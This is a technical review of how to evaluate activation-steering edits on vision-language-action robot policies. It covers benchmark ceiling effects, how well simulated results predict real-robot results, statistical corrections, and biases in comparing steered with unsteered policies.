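The policy in *NF-VLA* (2026) completed 1,967 of 2,000 LIBERO rollouts, or 98.35%, so steering could raise its success rate by at most 1.65 points. This is a ceiling effect, meaning the test is too easy to distinguish good policies from better ones. If steering halved the remaining failures, a tester would need about 2,800 unpaired rollouts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

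At a 98% success rate, a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin needs only about 100 rollouts per policy, but on easy tasks the success rate can stay the same while the policy becomes less accurate. If a bowl may land anywhere within 5 cm of the plate's centre and the policy usually misses the centre by 1 cm, steering could triple the error without causing any failures.

Miao and colleagues avoided ceiling effects on LIBERO and MetaWorld by testing COAST on partly trained policies. For LIBERO, they chose the first saved version of π0.5 that succeeded at least occasionally on most tasks. For MetaWorld, they used one saved after 5,000 of 30,000 training steps. These versions produced the failures that COAST needs and left room for steering to raise or lower the success rate.

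An unfinished policy may fail because it hasn't yet learned a movement, and a filter that corrects this may do nothing for a finished policy that fails because the scene is unusual. Even with COAST, the early version of π0.5 reached only 80% on LIBERO-Long, while Tang and colleagues list 92.4% for the finished policy without steering. An early version can also produce too few successes. Miao and colleagues' stated rule was to leave out tasks with fewer than three successes or three failures, yet they steered a task with only one success in fifteen rollouts (7%).

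COAST may do more than make up for missing training, since it also helped fully trained policies in RoboCasa, where even those often fail. Miao and colleagues steered five successive versions of Diffusion Policy there, and the average gain grew from about 8 points for the earliest to 16 for the latest. These figures probably overstate the benefit because they come from the best of several settings. Even the latest version succeeded in only about a third of its unsteered attempts, so the results don't show what COAST would do to a policy that already succeeds 98% of the time.

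Miao and colleagues steered π0.5 on 18 MetaWorld tasks where it already did well, using the version of COAST that needs no examples of failure. The success rate did not fall on any task, and it stayed at 100% on sixteen of them. But they reported only the best of six settings for each task, so a setting that lowered success would not appear in the results.

Testers can also obtain failures by changing the scene, which lets them use a finished policy. When Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped objects' positions, π0.5 succeeded about 20% of the time, so testers have both successes and failures to compare. New tasks in familiar scenes are less suitable because π0.5 almost never completes them.

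### Collisions, force and near misses

LIBERO's success check ignores how the robot reached the goal. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus change the scenes but also report only success rates.

Other benchmarks cover some of what a LIBERO score leaves out. SafeVLA-Bench sets limits on contact force, SafeLIBERO counts collisions, and ForesightSafety-VLA records near misses. If a steering edit lowers the arm or speeds it up, these measures may show harm well before the success rate drops.

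### The case for LIBERO

LIBERO is still a sensible place to start. A tester can run thousands of rollouts without supervising a robot, whereas 2,000 three-minute attempts on hardware would take 100 hours of someone's time. The saved starting states make paired tests easy. Because so many studies report LIBERO results, a tester can also check that an unsteered policy performs as published before steering it. A large gap usually points to a set-up mistake, such as a wrong camera image or action scale.

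The shared format also makes the harder versions easy to adopt. Zhou and colleagues designed LIBERO-PRO as an add-on to the existing benchmark, so a lab that has already tested an edit in the standard scenes can repeat the test with the objects moved.

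## How well do simulated results predict results on a physical robot?

Recent simulators often rank policies in nearly the same order as tests on a physical robot do. This agreement is less useful for evaluating steering, because the policies compared often differ in success rate by tens of percentage points, whereas steering may change a policy's success rate by only a few. A simulator can rank very different policies correctly and still show a small change in the wrong direction.

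### Causes of the sim-to-real gap

A policy trained on real camera images may behave differently on rendered ones. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy two real robot set-ups. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulated arm's default colours but succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts with one of the colour schemes copied from the real arm.

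To reduce such effects, the researchers put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm. On drawer tasks, this reduced the average difference between simulated and real success rates from 27 to 14 percentage points. When they matched the drawer and the arm but kept the simulated background, the difference rose to 33 points, so making images only partly realistic can make a simulation worse at predicting real results.

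Simulated and real results can also differ because of the low-level controller, which converts each of the policy's actions into motor forces. The same command can move a simulated arm and a real one along different paths. Li and colleagues replayed commands from the real robot in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the two paths nearly matched. Before this adjustment, a replayed demonstration missed the drinks can that the real arm had picked up. However, the commands came from ordinary demonstrations, so the match may be poorer for an arm that steering has made much faster. Babu and colleagues got their most favourable speed results in Li and colleagues' simulated scenes, under the name SimplerEnv.

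Contact and friction are hard to reproduce in simulation because testers rarely measure them. SIMPLER used typical densities for each object's material, sometimes obtained by asking GPT-4. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to estimate mass and friction. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) manually adjusted the friction of some objects and of the gripper's fingertips, because small errors can determine whether a robot can stack or insert an object. Steering can make these errors matter more. For example, if a robot is steered to pick up a mug by its handle, the mug may swing or slip between the fingers, depending on friction that hardly affects a grasp of the rim.

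Sensors add noise as well. A simulator can supply exact joint positions and clean images, but a real robot's readings fluctuate and its camera images may be blurred. Noise also affects the data used to fit steering methods. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted linear observers to recordings from LIBERO and from DROID and measured their accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average:

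R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the quantity)

The observers read the robot's position equally well in both datasets, but their R² for actions was about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO. The researchers offer two possible explanations: real action data is noisier, and policies trained on LIBERO learn a rigid link between the arm's position and its next action because the demonstrations are scripted. Human operators in fact recorded the LIBERO demonstrations, though these are much more uniform than DROID's. Noise alone could account for a drop of this size. If an observer predicts the intended movement perfectly, but the recorded actions also contain random noise with half the variance of that movement, R² is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67.

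An observer for gripper height may therefore transfer to real data better than one for speed. But a lower R² doesn't show that steering will be weaker, because the network may represent the intended movement just as clearly on DROID.

### Inference delay

LIBERO pauses the simulation while a policy computes its next actions, so a policy that needs six seconds per call can score as well as one that needs a tenth of a second. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how long 18 open VLAs take per call on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough for a robot to carry. Times ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. Only 10 of the 19 configurations produced at least 20 actions per second, the rate at which LIBERO's controller uses them. Model size explained little of the variation. The slowest model took 6.3 seconds because it generated each chunk of actions as 208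 separate tokens.

Better software can cut these times. Compiling π0.5, running it with a specialised program and storing its weights in four bits reduced the time per call from 318 to 44 milliseconds. But these changes can alter the policy's actions, and compilation sometimes flipped a gripper command. An observer fitted to the original network in simulation may therefore need to be checked again on the version that runs on the robot.

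*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how added delay affects success on LIBERO tasks in which the target moves. With a plate moving at 10 cm per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut π0.5's success at setting a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets barely moved, even 200 milliseconds changed success by only a few percentage points. Delay is therefore a minor problem when a mug is standing on a table, but a serious one when a person is holding it out or it is rolling away after the arm knocked it over.

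Delay does harm in two ways. The robot acts on older images, and if it waits for each new chunk of actions, it also keeps stopping. Wen and colleagues found that both effects resemble a faster target. They multiply the target's real speed by

λ = 1 + a · (s − s₀)/s₀ + b · I/H

where s is the average age of the image behind an action, s₀ is its age without delay, and the robot pauses for I steps after every H actions. The constants a and b depend on the task and policy. In the bowl-and-plate task, π0.5 executes five actions per call, so s₀ is 2 steps of 50 milliseconds. A delay of 100 milliseconds raises s to 4 and I to 2. With the fitted values a = 0.33 and b = 0.32,

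λ = 1 + 0.33 · (4 − 2)/2 + 0.32 · 2/5 = 1.46

With a delay, a plate moving at 10 cm per second is about as hard to hit as one moving at 14.6 cm per second without a delay.

The same formula gives an idea of how much the delay from a slow steering method might matter. COAST adds 31 milliseconds to a 127-millisecond call, which would raise λ from 1.58 to 1.72, as if the plate were moving 9% faster. This effect would not appear in standard LIBERO. The observer's 1% overhead would hardly matter in either setting.

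Delay can also change which policy is best. With a 200-millisecond delay, π0.5 did best at setting a bowl on a slow-moving plate, but GR00T N1.7 did best when the plate moved fast. Success also depends on what the robot does while it waits for new actions. When the robot continued its earlier actions instead of stopping, π0.5's success rate at dropping an object into a moving basket rose from 48.5% to 81.5%, but GR00T's rose only from 30% to 32%.

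### Pearson correlation and rank violations

To judge a simulator, testers run several policies both in the simulator and on a robot and compare the two sets of success rates. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, with averages R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, near 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. It can be 1 even if every simulated rate is 20 percentage points too high.

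Li and colleagues point out that r, the correlation between simulated and real success rates, depends heavily on how much the policies' success rates vary. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 75% and 80% of real rollouts and in 66%, 60% and 64% of simulated ones. The correlation is −0.33, so the simulator doesn't help the tester choose between them. If the tester adds an untrained policy that always fails in both settings, r rises to 0.99.

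They therefore introduced a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Lower is better. Here is an example with three policies:

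| Policy | Real | Simulated | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

The simulator puts only A and B in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.05, so MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.033. The correlation is 0.97. If the simulated scores for A, B and C had instead been 0.65, 0.30 and 0.60, only B and C would have been in the wrong order, but their real rates differ by 0.35, so MMRV would have been 0.233.

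MMRV gives little weight to misranking two policies that perform almost equally well on the physical robot. This suits someone choosing between policies, because picking the slightly worse one matters little. But it makes MMRV a poor guide to steering, because the harm done by a steering edit is often a small drop in performance.

### SIMPLER and its successors

SIMPLER established the approach of taking policies trained on real data, testing them in a simulator, and checking the results against a real robot. Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 paired evaluations. For six policies on a Google robot, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.924, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. They also tried an open-loop test, ranking the policies by how closely their predicted actions matched recorded demonstrations. Its correlation with real success was only 0.308, and its MMRV was 0.375.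 One of the six policies had barely begun training, which made it an easy case for both methods and probably raised the correlations.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. It uses five recent VLAs and nine tasks, which the researchers also set up on the DROID platform. They changed the images, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object, and calculated the correlation between simulated and real results separately for each kind of change. The table shows the averages next to the results other developers report for their own simulators.

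| Simulator | Who tested it | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Its developers | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| SIMPLER | Nine-task comparison | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | Nine-task comparison | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | Nine-task comparison | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies in it | Nine-task comparison | 0.878 | 0.015 |
| SimFoundry | Its developers | 0.911 | 0.018 |
| H2RBench | Its developers | 0.89 | 0.06 |

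The two results for SIMPLER show how much these figures depend on the test. The later comparison used a different robot and newer policies, and it didn't include a barely trained policy, which would have widened the range of performance. It also used only five real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and change, or 45 per policy for each kind of change. The standard error of a success rate is then up to 7.5 percentage points, so some of the "wrong" rankings may be due to chance in the real tests.

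The averages also combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real-robot ranking when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the images changed.

Fine-tuning the policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task made REALM's results agree better with the real ones. With twenty, the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would harm the policies than it was without fine-tuning. Finding the right amount requires real results to compare against. Fine-tuning also complicates tests of steering because it changes the policy's weights, so an observer or a filter fitted to the original network may no longer fit. If so, the tester would have to fit the edit again, and would then be testing a different edit on a different network from the ones on the robot.

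*SimFoundry*, developed by Ranawaka and colleagues, reduces the work of building the simulator. From a single video of a real scene, the system creates a 3D model of each object, estimates its position and physical properties, and assembles an interactive copy of the scene. Ranawaka and colleagues compared simulated and real results on seven tasks with one-armed and two-armed robots. They report a correlation more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS, an earlier simulator built from scans of real scenes. However, they tested PolaRiS without the light fine-tuning in the simulator that its developers recommend, so the comparison doesn't show its best performance.

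SimFoundry compared only three policies on three of its seven tasks. A correlation across three policies is weak evidence. If the simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, r would still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time, compared with about 2% for five policies. Averaging over seven tasks makes a lucky result less likely, but more policies per task would help more.

Xiao and colleagues' H2RBench compares four methods of teaching robots from videos of people. For each method and task, the researchers trained one policy for the simulator and another for the robot. The correlation therefore shows whether a training method does equally well in both settings, not whether a single policy does. The steering equivalent would be to fit one observer in simulation and another on the robot. A good result would support the method but not any particular edit.

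H2RBench's correlation also pools all the tasks. In simulation, the methods put a mug on a plate in 57–82% of rollouts but fit a ring over a peg in only 2–35%. If fitting the ring is also harder on the real robot, the pooled correlation could be high even if the simulator often ranked the methods wrongly within each task.

### Simulators that generate video

Another kind of simulator is a neural network that generates video, with no explicit model of objects or forces. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on recordings of a surgical robot. Given the current image and the policy's next twelve actions, the network generates the next twelve frames. The policy then chooses new actions based on the last of these frames, so the test is closed-loop. The approach suits soft tissue and thread, which conventional simulators model badly.

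The researchers tested three VLAs on four suturing tasks, each halfway through training and at the end. Success rates in the generated videos correlated with real success rates at 0.718 when people judged the videos and 0.756 when a trained classifier did. With human judges, the correlation ranged from 0.47 for passing a needle between grippers to 0.84 for tying a knot. Each policy had only ten real rollouts per task, so these figures are rough.

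On average, the simulated success rate was 14 percentage points too high. The network sometimes showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. A version trained only on successful recordings overestimated success by 32.5 points, because its training data contained few examples of failure.

This kind of error can hide the harm that steering does. Suppose the simulator shows a fraction q of real failures as successes. If the real success rate is p, the simulated rate is

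p + q(1 − p)

With q = 0.5, a policy whose real success rate falls from 90% to 70% under steering appears to fall from 95% to 85% in the simulator, which is only half the real drop. The error may also be larger for a steered arm than for an unsteered one, because steering can take the arm to places that are rare in the training recordings, and there the network may predict the successful outcome it has seen most often.

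Generated video also contains no record of contact forces or the gripper's true height. To check whether the arm stayed below 10 cm, a tester would have to estimate its height from the images or add up the commanded movements, which the real arm may not have followed exactly. The timing can also differ. Zbinden and colleagues' simulator calls the policy for new actions every 1.2 seconds of simulated time. On the robot, the policies executed twenty actions before each new call, which takes about 0.7 seconds for π0 and 1.3 seconds for the GR00T models at the rates they were trained for.

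### Can a simulator get the direction of a steering effect wrong?

The best test of how well simulation predicts physical results would be to run the same edit on the same tasks in a simulator and on a robot. Häon et al., Buurmeijer et al. and Miao et al. all tested steering in both settings, but with different tasks in each. Buurmeijer et al.'s grasping tests still illustrate how a simulated result might reverse on a physical robot. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the robot used the preferred grasp.

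| Method | Wine bottle in LIBERO | Coffee mug on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 28% | 14% |
| Prompting | 40% | 46% |
| Overwriting neurons | 3% | 38% |
| Observer | 73% | 74% |

Overwriting neurons lowered the share by 25 points in simulation and raised it by 24 points on the robot. Across the four methods, simulated and robot results still have a correlation of 0.72, about as high as in VLA-Arena and Cosmos-Surg-dVRK.

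The simulator may not have caused the reversal, because the tasks also differed. One was to grasp a bottle by its base and the other to grasp a mug by its handle. Even on the physical arm alone, prompting seemed to have opposite effects on two similar tasks. With prompting, the robot chose the banana over the fork in 40% of rollouts, down from 52%, and the glass bowl over the plastic one in 62%, up from 48%. With fifty rollouts per method, both changes could be due to chance.

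An invented example shows that the same thing can happen when the tasks do match. Five unrelated policies, A to E, and a steered version of D have these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% |
| B | 40% | 38% |
| C | 60% | 52% |
| D | 75% | 70% |
| D, steered | 70% | 74% |
| E | 90% | 84% |

The correlation is 0.99 and MMRV is 0.017, slightly better than SimFoundry's figures. But the edit reduces performance by 5 points on the robot and appears to improve it by 4 in the simulator. This could happen if, for example, the edit lowers the gripper. A lower gripper might reach small objects more reliably in both settings, but on the real table its fingers would also drag on the surface, which the simulator models as almost frictionless.

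There is a good argument that small effects should transfer better than this. The steered and unsteered policies share their weights, so the simulator's faults should affect both in much the same way. If e is the simulated success rate minus the real one,

simulated effect = real effect + (e_steered − e_unsteered)

If a simulator overestimates the success rates of both the steered and unsteered policies by 10 percentage points, the difference between them is still exactly right. The accuracy of the estimated steering effect therefore depends on how similar the two errors are.

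Suppose the real success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the simulator has a correlation of 0.91. The best straight-line prediction of a policy's real rate will then typically be off by

25 · √(1 − 0.91²) ≈ 10 points

though part of this is random variation in the real tests. If the errors for the steered and unsteered policies have a correlation of c, the error in the effect is typically 10 · √(2(1 − c)) points. The last column shows how often a real effect of 5 points would then appear with the wrong sign, assuming normally distributed errors and unlimited simulated rollouts.

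| Correlation between the errors, c | Typical error in the effect | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points | 36% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 points | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1.4 points | under 0.1% |

A simulator can therefore be excellent or nearly useless for measuring the effects of steering, depending on c, and we can't infer c from how well simulated and physical results correlate across unrelated policies. c may stay close to 1 if an edit slightly changes which object the robot picks, but probably won't if the edit changes how the arm touches things.

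Some studies have checked whether simulators predict how changes to the scene, rather than to the policy's activations, affect a single policy's success. The results are mixed. Li and colleagues changed the table's surface on the physical robot and in the SIMPLER simulator. New plain colours lowered success by 4% on the robot and 2% in SIMPLER, and new patterns lowered it by 25% and 24%, respectively. In simulation, Octo-Base was also more sensitive than another policy to the colour of the robot's arm. When the researchers covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than the other policy's.

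VLA-Arena did worse in the nine-task comparison. It ranked the policies fairly well, but layout changes harmed them most in VLA-Arena, while unfamiliar objects harmed them most on the robot. In REALM, the most and least harmful changes were the same as on the robot.

Ranawaka and colleagues compared simulated and real results after changing the policy itself. They fine-tuned the DROID version of π0.5 on simulated demonstrations. On the tasks in the training data, success rose from 30% to 61% in simulation and from 28% to 46% on the robot. Simulation correctly predicted an improvement, but the gain was 31 points in simulation and 18 on the robot. On tasks outside the training data, success fell by 4 points in simulation and did not change on the robot. They also fine-tuned a version of π0.5 that had not been specialised for DROID. On the trained tasks, its success rate was 10 points lower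 than the other fine-tuned policy's in simulation, but only 1 point lower on the robot.

Fine-tuning differs from steering, and policies trained on a simulator's own data may do especially well in that simulator. These results still suggest that simulation can reveal a large effect but can't settle a difference of a few points. To validate a simulator for steering, a tester could run several edits both in simulation and on the robot, then correlate the edits' effects in the two settings rather than the success rates. If some edits help and others harm, the tester could also count how often an effect has the same sign in both settings.

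### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A tester who has a robot doesn't have to choose between many biased simulated rollouts and a few real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, which combines them by a method called prediction-powered inference. The tester runs the policy from many starting states in the simulator. For a small random sample of these states, the tester also sets up the same scene on the robot and runs the policy there. The difference between the real and simulated results in this sample is an estimate of the simulator's bias:

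estimate = simulated mean over all states + (real mean − simulated mean in the paired sample)

If the policy succeeds in 80% of all simulated rollouts, and in the paired sample it succeeds in 62% of real and 78% of simulated ones, the estimate is

0.80 + (0.62 − 0.78) = 0.64

In the paired sample, the success rate was 78% in simulation and 62% on the robot, so the simulator overestimated success by 16 points. The method subtracts this gap from the simulated rate across all states, 80%, to get an estimate of 64%. This is higher than the 62% measured on the robot because the sampled states were slightly harder than average in simulation.

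Whether this is more precise than using the real rollouts alone depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree on individual starting states. With N simulated rollouts and n pairs, the standard error is approximately

√[var(S)/N + var(R − S)/n]

where R and S are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With 100 real rollouts and no simulator, the standard error in the example is 4.9 points. Add 2,000 simulated rollouts, and it falls to 4.3 points if the real and simulated outcomes disagree in 20 of the 100 pairs. To reach that precision on the robot alone would take about 129 rollouts, so the simulator saves 22% of the work. SureSim's developers report savings of a similar size, over 20–25%, in tests with a diffusion policy and a fine-tuned π0.

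If the outcomes disagree in 30 of the 100 pairs, the standard error rises to 5.3 points, higher than if the tester had ignored the simulator. The tester can avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight when they agree poorly with the real ones.

The same correction works for a steering effect. The tester runs the steered and unsteered policies from each starting state and uses the difference between them in place of the success rate. Suppose steering appears to gain 4 points across 2,000 simulated states. In 100 of these states, which the tester also sets up on the robot, it gains 3 points in simulation but loses 5 in reality. The corrected effect is

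4 + (−5 − 3) = −4 points

so the correction reverses the sign.

The estimate is still very uncertain. If steering changes the outcome in 18 of the 100 real states, the real rollouts alone give a standard error of 4.2 points. If it changes the outcome equally often in simulation, but in unrelated states, adding the simulated results at full weight raises the standard error to 6.0 points. At that weight, the simulator improves precision only if it predicts fairly well which starting states the edit will help or harm. When the effects vary by the same amount in both settings, their correlation across starting states must be above 0.5, and it can be lower even if the average effects are identical.

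The method also requires the paired states to be a random sample of the simulated ones. If a laboratory recreates only the scenes that are easy to set up, the correction will apply to those scenes but may be wrong for the rest. Video simulators make this pairing easier because they can start from a photograph of the real scene. Zbinden and colleagues started each simulated rollout from the first camera image of a real one, so they got matched pairs without rebuilding any scenes.

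## What distorts a comparison between steered and unsteered policies?

A difference between steered and unsteered results measures the effect of steering only if nothing else differs between the two tests, and often something else does. One method may have had labelled examples or more tuning, the alternatives may be weak, or the robot may have run under different conditions. More rollouts make the estimate more precise but don't remove these biases. Most of them favour the new method, because its developers usually design the test and spend more time on their own method than on the alternatives.

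### Unequal information

Babu and colleagues' trained controller practised each task before the test, but the unsteered policy and the constant edits did not, which biases the success rate towards the trained controller. LIBERO also saves only fifty starting states per task, so a controller trained in the same environment may have practised from the states used in the test. Evaluators can correct for these problems by reserving some starting states for the test and including a second controller trained only for success.

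Labels can also distort a comparison when only some methods use them. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their observer to fifty rollouts with known grasps, while prompting and overwriting neurons used no labels. Part of the observer's lead with the coffee mug may therefore come from the labels rather than from how it edits activations. The same rollouts could have helped the other methods. For example, a tester could choose neurons whose activations differ most between handle and rim grasps, rather than by the words associated with them.

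If the methods can't be given equal information, the results should report the groups separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues do this for their method, PSG, which strengthens the instruction's route through the image and weakens its direct route to the action. When objects were in swapped positions, PSG reached the right one in 76.5% of rollouts and another method, RSS, did so in 78.7%. Unlike PSG, RSS requires further training, so the researchers mark it as trained and leave it out of the ranking. If every policy needs new data, researchers can give them all the same data. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* fine-tunes all five of its policies on the same demonstrations of its newly built tasks.

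### Unequal tuning

A method looks better than it is if its developers choose the steering strength or layer using the same rollouts they report. COAST's gains are probably overstated for this reason, because the researchers reported the best of many settings for each task. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this effect for PSG. They had chosen its two weights on eleven tasks, using ten of the fifty starting states in the main test, so they rescored only the rollouts that shared neither a task nor a starting state with this selection. The table gives task success in LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with swapped positions. CAG is a rival method that strengthens the influence of the whole instruction.

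| Rollouts | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| The 280 unrelated to the selection | 13.9% | 17.1% | 28.2% |

PSG's gain over the unsteered policy falls from 24 to 14 percentage points, and its lead over CAG falls from 24 to 11.

A fair test needs new tasks as well as new starting states. In another test, the researchers used only starting states that had played no part in the selection, but the method still helped more on the tasks they had used for tuning. Successes rose from 13 to 44 of 60 on the three tuning tasks from this suite, and from 20 to 40 of 140 on the other seven. The exact weights don't seem to be the reason, because total successes stayed between 78 and 84 of 200 when the researchers varied the main weight from 1 to 8. The method probably works better on the three tasks they developed it with.

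The competing methods also need tuning. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran CAG at the strength its developers recommend, which is reasonable, but they had chosen PSG's weights for these benchmarks. The simplest remedy is to tune every method on the same development tasks with the same number of rollouts, then fix all settings before the test begins.

### Reusing the baseline rollouts

On the physical arm, Buurmeijer and colleagues used the same fifty unsteered rollouts to score the baseline and to fit the observer. This reuse is a limited problem because the steered rollouts were new, so the researchers didn't score the observer on its own training data.

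The larger problem is the order of the trials. The observer can't be built until the unsteered rollouts are over, so the steered ones have to come later. Anything that changes in between then looks like an effect of steering. Suppose that evening light gradually lowers a policy's success rate from 90% in the first rollout to 80% in the hundredth, and steering has no effect. If the first fifty rollouts are unsteered and the last fifty steered, steering will appear to lower the success rate by 5 percentage points. If steered and unsteered rollouts alternate, the apparent drop is only 0.1 points. The bias can also favour steering, for instance if the operator gets better at setting up the scene.

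To avoid this, a tester can fit the observer to one set of unsteered rollouts, then collect a second unsteered set as the baseline, interleaved with the steered rollouts. At fifty rollouts of three minutes each, the second set takes an extra two and a half hours.

### Weak or missing rivals

Comparing steering with a single badly chosen prompt makes steering look necessary. Häon and colleagues used one wording for each direction, including "fast risk place seal on blue plate". Buurmeijer and colleagues reported the better of two prompts for the wine bottle. Testing ten wordings would be stronger, and choosing among them takes no more work than choosing a layer and strength for an edit.

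An edit can change behaviour just by disturbing the network. Comparing it with random edits of the same size shows whether its direction matters. A single random edit, as in Häon and colleagues' tests, is not enough, because a chosen direction that is no different from a random one would still have the larger effect half the time. With 19 random edits, the chance that it would have the largest effect falls to 1 in 20.

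Random directions may also be too weak a control. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random edit typically changes an observer's reading by only about 2% as much as an edit of the same length along the observer's own direction. A stricter control is the difference between the average activations of two randomly chosen groups of rollouts, scaled to the right length. The network's activations vary along this direction, but it is unrelated to the user's request.

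If a simple output filter can correct the robot's commands, a comparison that omits it or includes only a poor filter makes an activation edit look more useful than it is. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests of lift limits, clipping worked well, while rejection sampling satisfied the constraint in fewer than 10% of rollouts even with 100 samples. With rejection sampling as the only filter, the edit would have seemed to have no serious competitor outside the network.

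Scaling a policy's commands is a simpler way to speed up a robot arm than editing the policy's activations. OpenVLA outputs how far the gripper should move in each step, so multiplying these distances by 1.26 should make the arm roughly 26% faster, as long as the motors can keep up. Babu and colleagues' trained controller achieved the same increase in the tasks based on BridgeData V2. They compared it with constant edits and the unsteered policy, but not with scaled commands, so their results don't show that speeding up the arm requires an activation edit.

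**Unmatched strengths.** For the same test, Babu and colleagues list only one constant strength, 20, which was the one that did the most damage in LIBERO. A weaker constant might have matched the trained controller in both speed and success.

### Demonstrations that already contain the behaviour

Steering is easier if the policy has already learned the behaviour. Häon and colleagues recorded 25 penguin demonstrations at each of three heights and didn't mention the height in the instruction. This design is sound for their question, which was whether neurons associated with "low" could bring out a behaviour that nobody had labelled. It provides less evidence about steering a policy whose demonstrations all follow similar paths, because the edit would then have to produce a new movement instead of selecting one of three familiar ones.

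The missing labels also put prompting at a disadvantage. If the instructions had included "low" or "high", the prompt might have worked as well as the edit.

Testers can report how often the arm moves low in the training data and in unsteered rollouts. If they control the training, they can also train a second policy without the demonstrations of low movement. If the steering edit still lowers the arm in that policy, the effect doesn't depend on those demonstrations.

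### Run settings

Two runs of the same policy can give different results because of settings that papers mention only in an appendix, if at all.

- **Checkpoint.** Published scores may come from a different saved version of the policy or from different software. For standard LIBERO, Zhang, Li and colleagues ran π0.5 with and without PSG themselves and got 95.2% and 96.7%. They copied the scores of seven other methods from earlier papers and marked them. The cost of 1.5 points is therefore a fair comparison, while small differences from the copied scores mean little.
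- **Step limit.** A generous limit, such as Babu and colleagues' 900 steps, hides slowness. Testers who record the step at which each rollout succeeds can later work out the success rate for any shorter limit without running the robot again.
- **Actions per call.** Zhang, Li and colleagues executed five of π0.5's ten predicted actions. They had SmolVLA execute ten per call, where its default is fifty. Such changes are harmless as long as the steered and unsteered versions of a policy use the same number.
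- **Delay.** The software that intercepts activations can slow the policy down even when it changes nothing. On a physical robot, this makes steering look more harmful than the edit itself is. The unsteered policy should therefore run with the same software and an edit of zero.

An edit of zero is also a good way to find programming errors, since it should leave the actions unchanged. Zhang, Li and colleagues made this check at the first call of every rollout, and their modified model reproduced the original π0.5. New evaluation software needs a similar check. According to a Chinese news report, *上海交大发布一站式评测工具RoboScopeKit* (Yang Liang, 2026), a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University compared its faster evaluation tool with an official one over 5,000 rollouts, and every rollout had the same outcome and ended at the same step with both tools.

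### Bugs in the benchmark

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Faster and Better?* that a simulator's bugs often affect a policy and its modified version unequally. They studied methods that speed up a VLA by approximating its computation, and noticed that the approximations sometimes scored higher than the original policy. Their comparison resembles an evaluation of steering, which also compares a policy with a modified version of itself.

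Seven benchmarks, including LIBERO and several of its variants, had 22 bugs between them. In one task from the RoboTwin simulator, the instruction is to put a shoe on a mat, but the success check also requires the toe to point a certain way. The original policy scored 65% and a faster version scored 68%. Once the check accepted both orientations, the original scored 74% and the faster version 69%. In another task, the robot has to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin. The faster version sometimes knocked the bottle off the table, and it rolled into the area that counts as the bin. When the check also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the faster version's score dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original's stayed at 24%.

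A bug in a task's success check can favour either policy, depending on which one meets the faulty condition. Steering is likely to trigger such bugs because it is meant to change how the robot moves. In one LIBERO-PRO task, the instruction was "turn on the stove", but the program checked that the stove was off. An edit that made the policy ignore its instructions might have raised its score there. On one LIBERO-PRO task, fixing the bugs raised the original policy's success rate by 52.8 points and moved it from last place to first.

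Using the same random seed also doesn't guarantee that two rollouts have the same starting conditions. In RoboTwin, the position of the clutter can depend on how many rollouts have already run, and the same scene can come with different instructions. In RoboCasa, two runs with the same seed can have different scenes in the same trial. LIBERO doesn't fix the version of MuJoCo, its physics engine, and a different version can change the images the policy receives. Testers should therefore check that the instructions, object positions and first camera images match before treating two rollouts as a pair.

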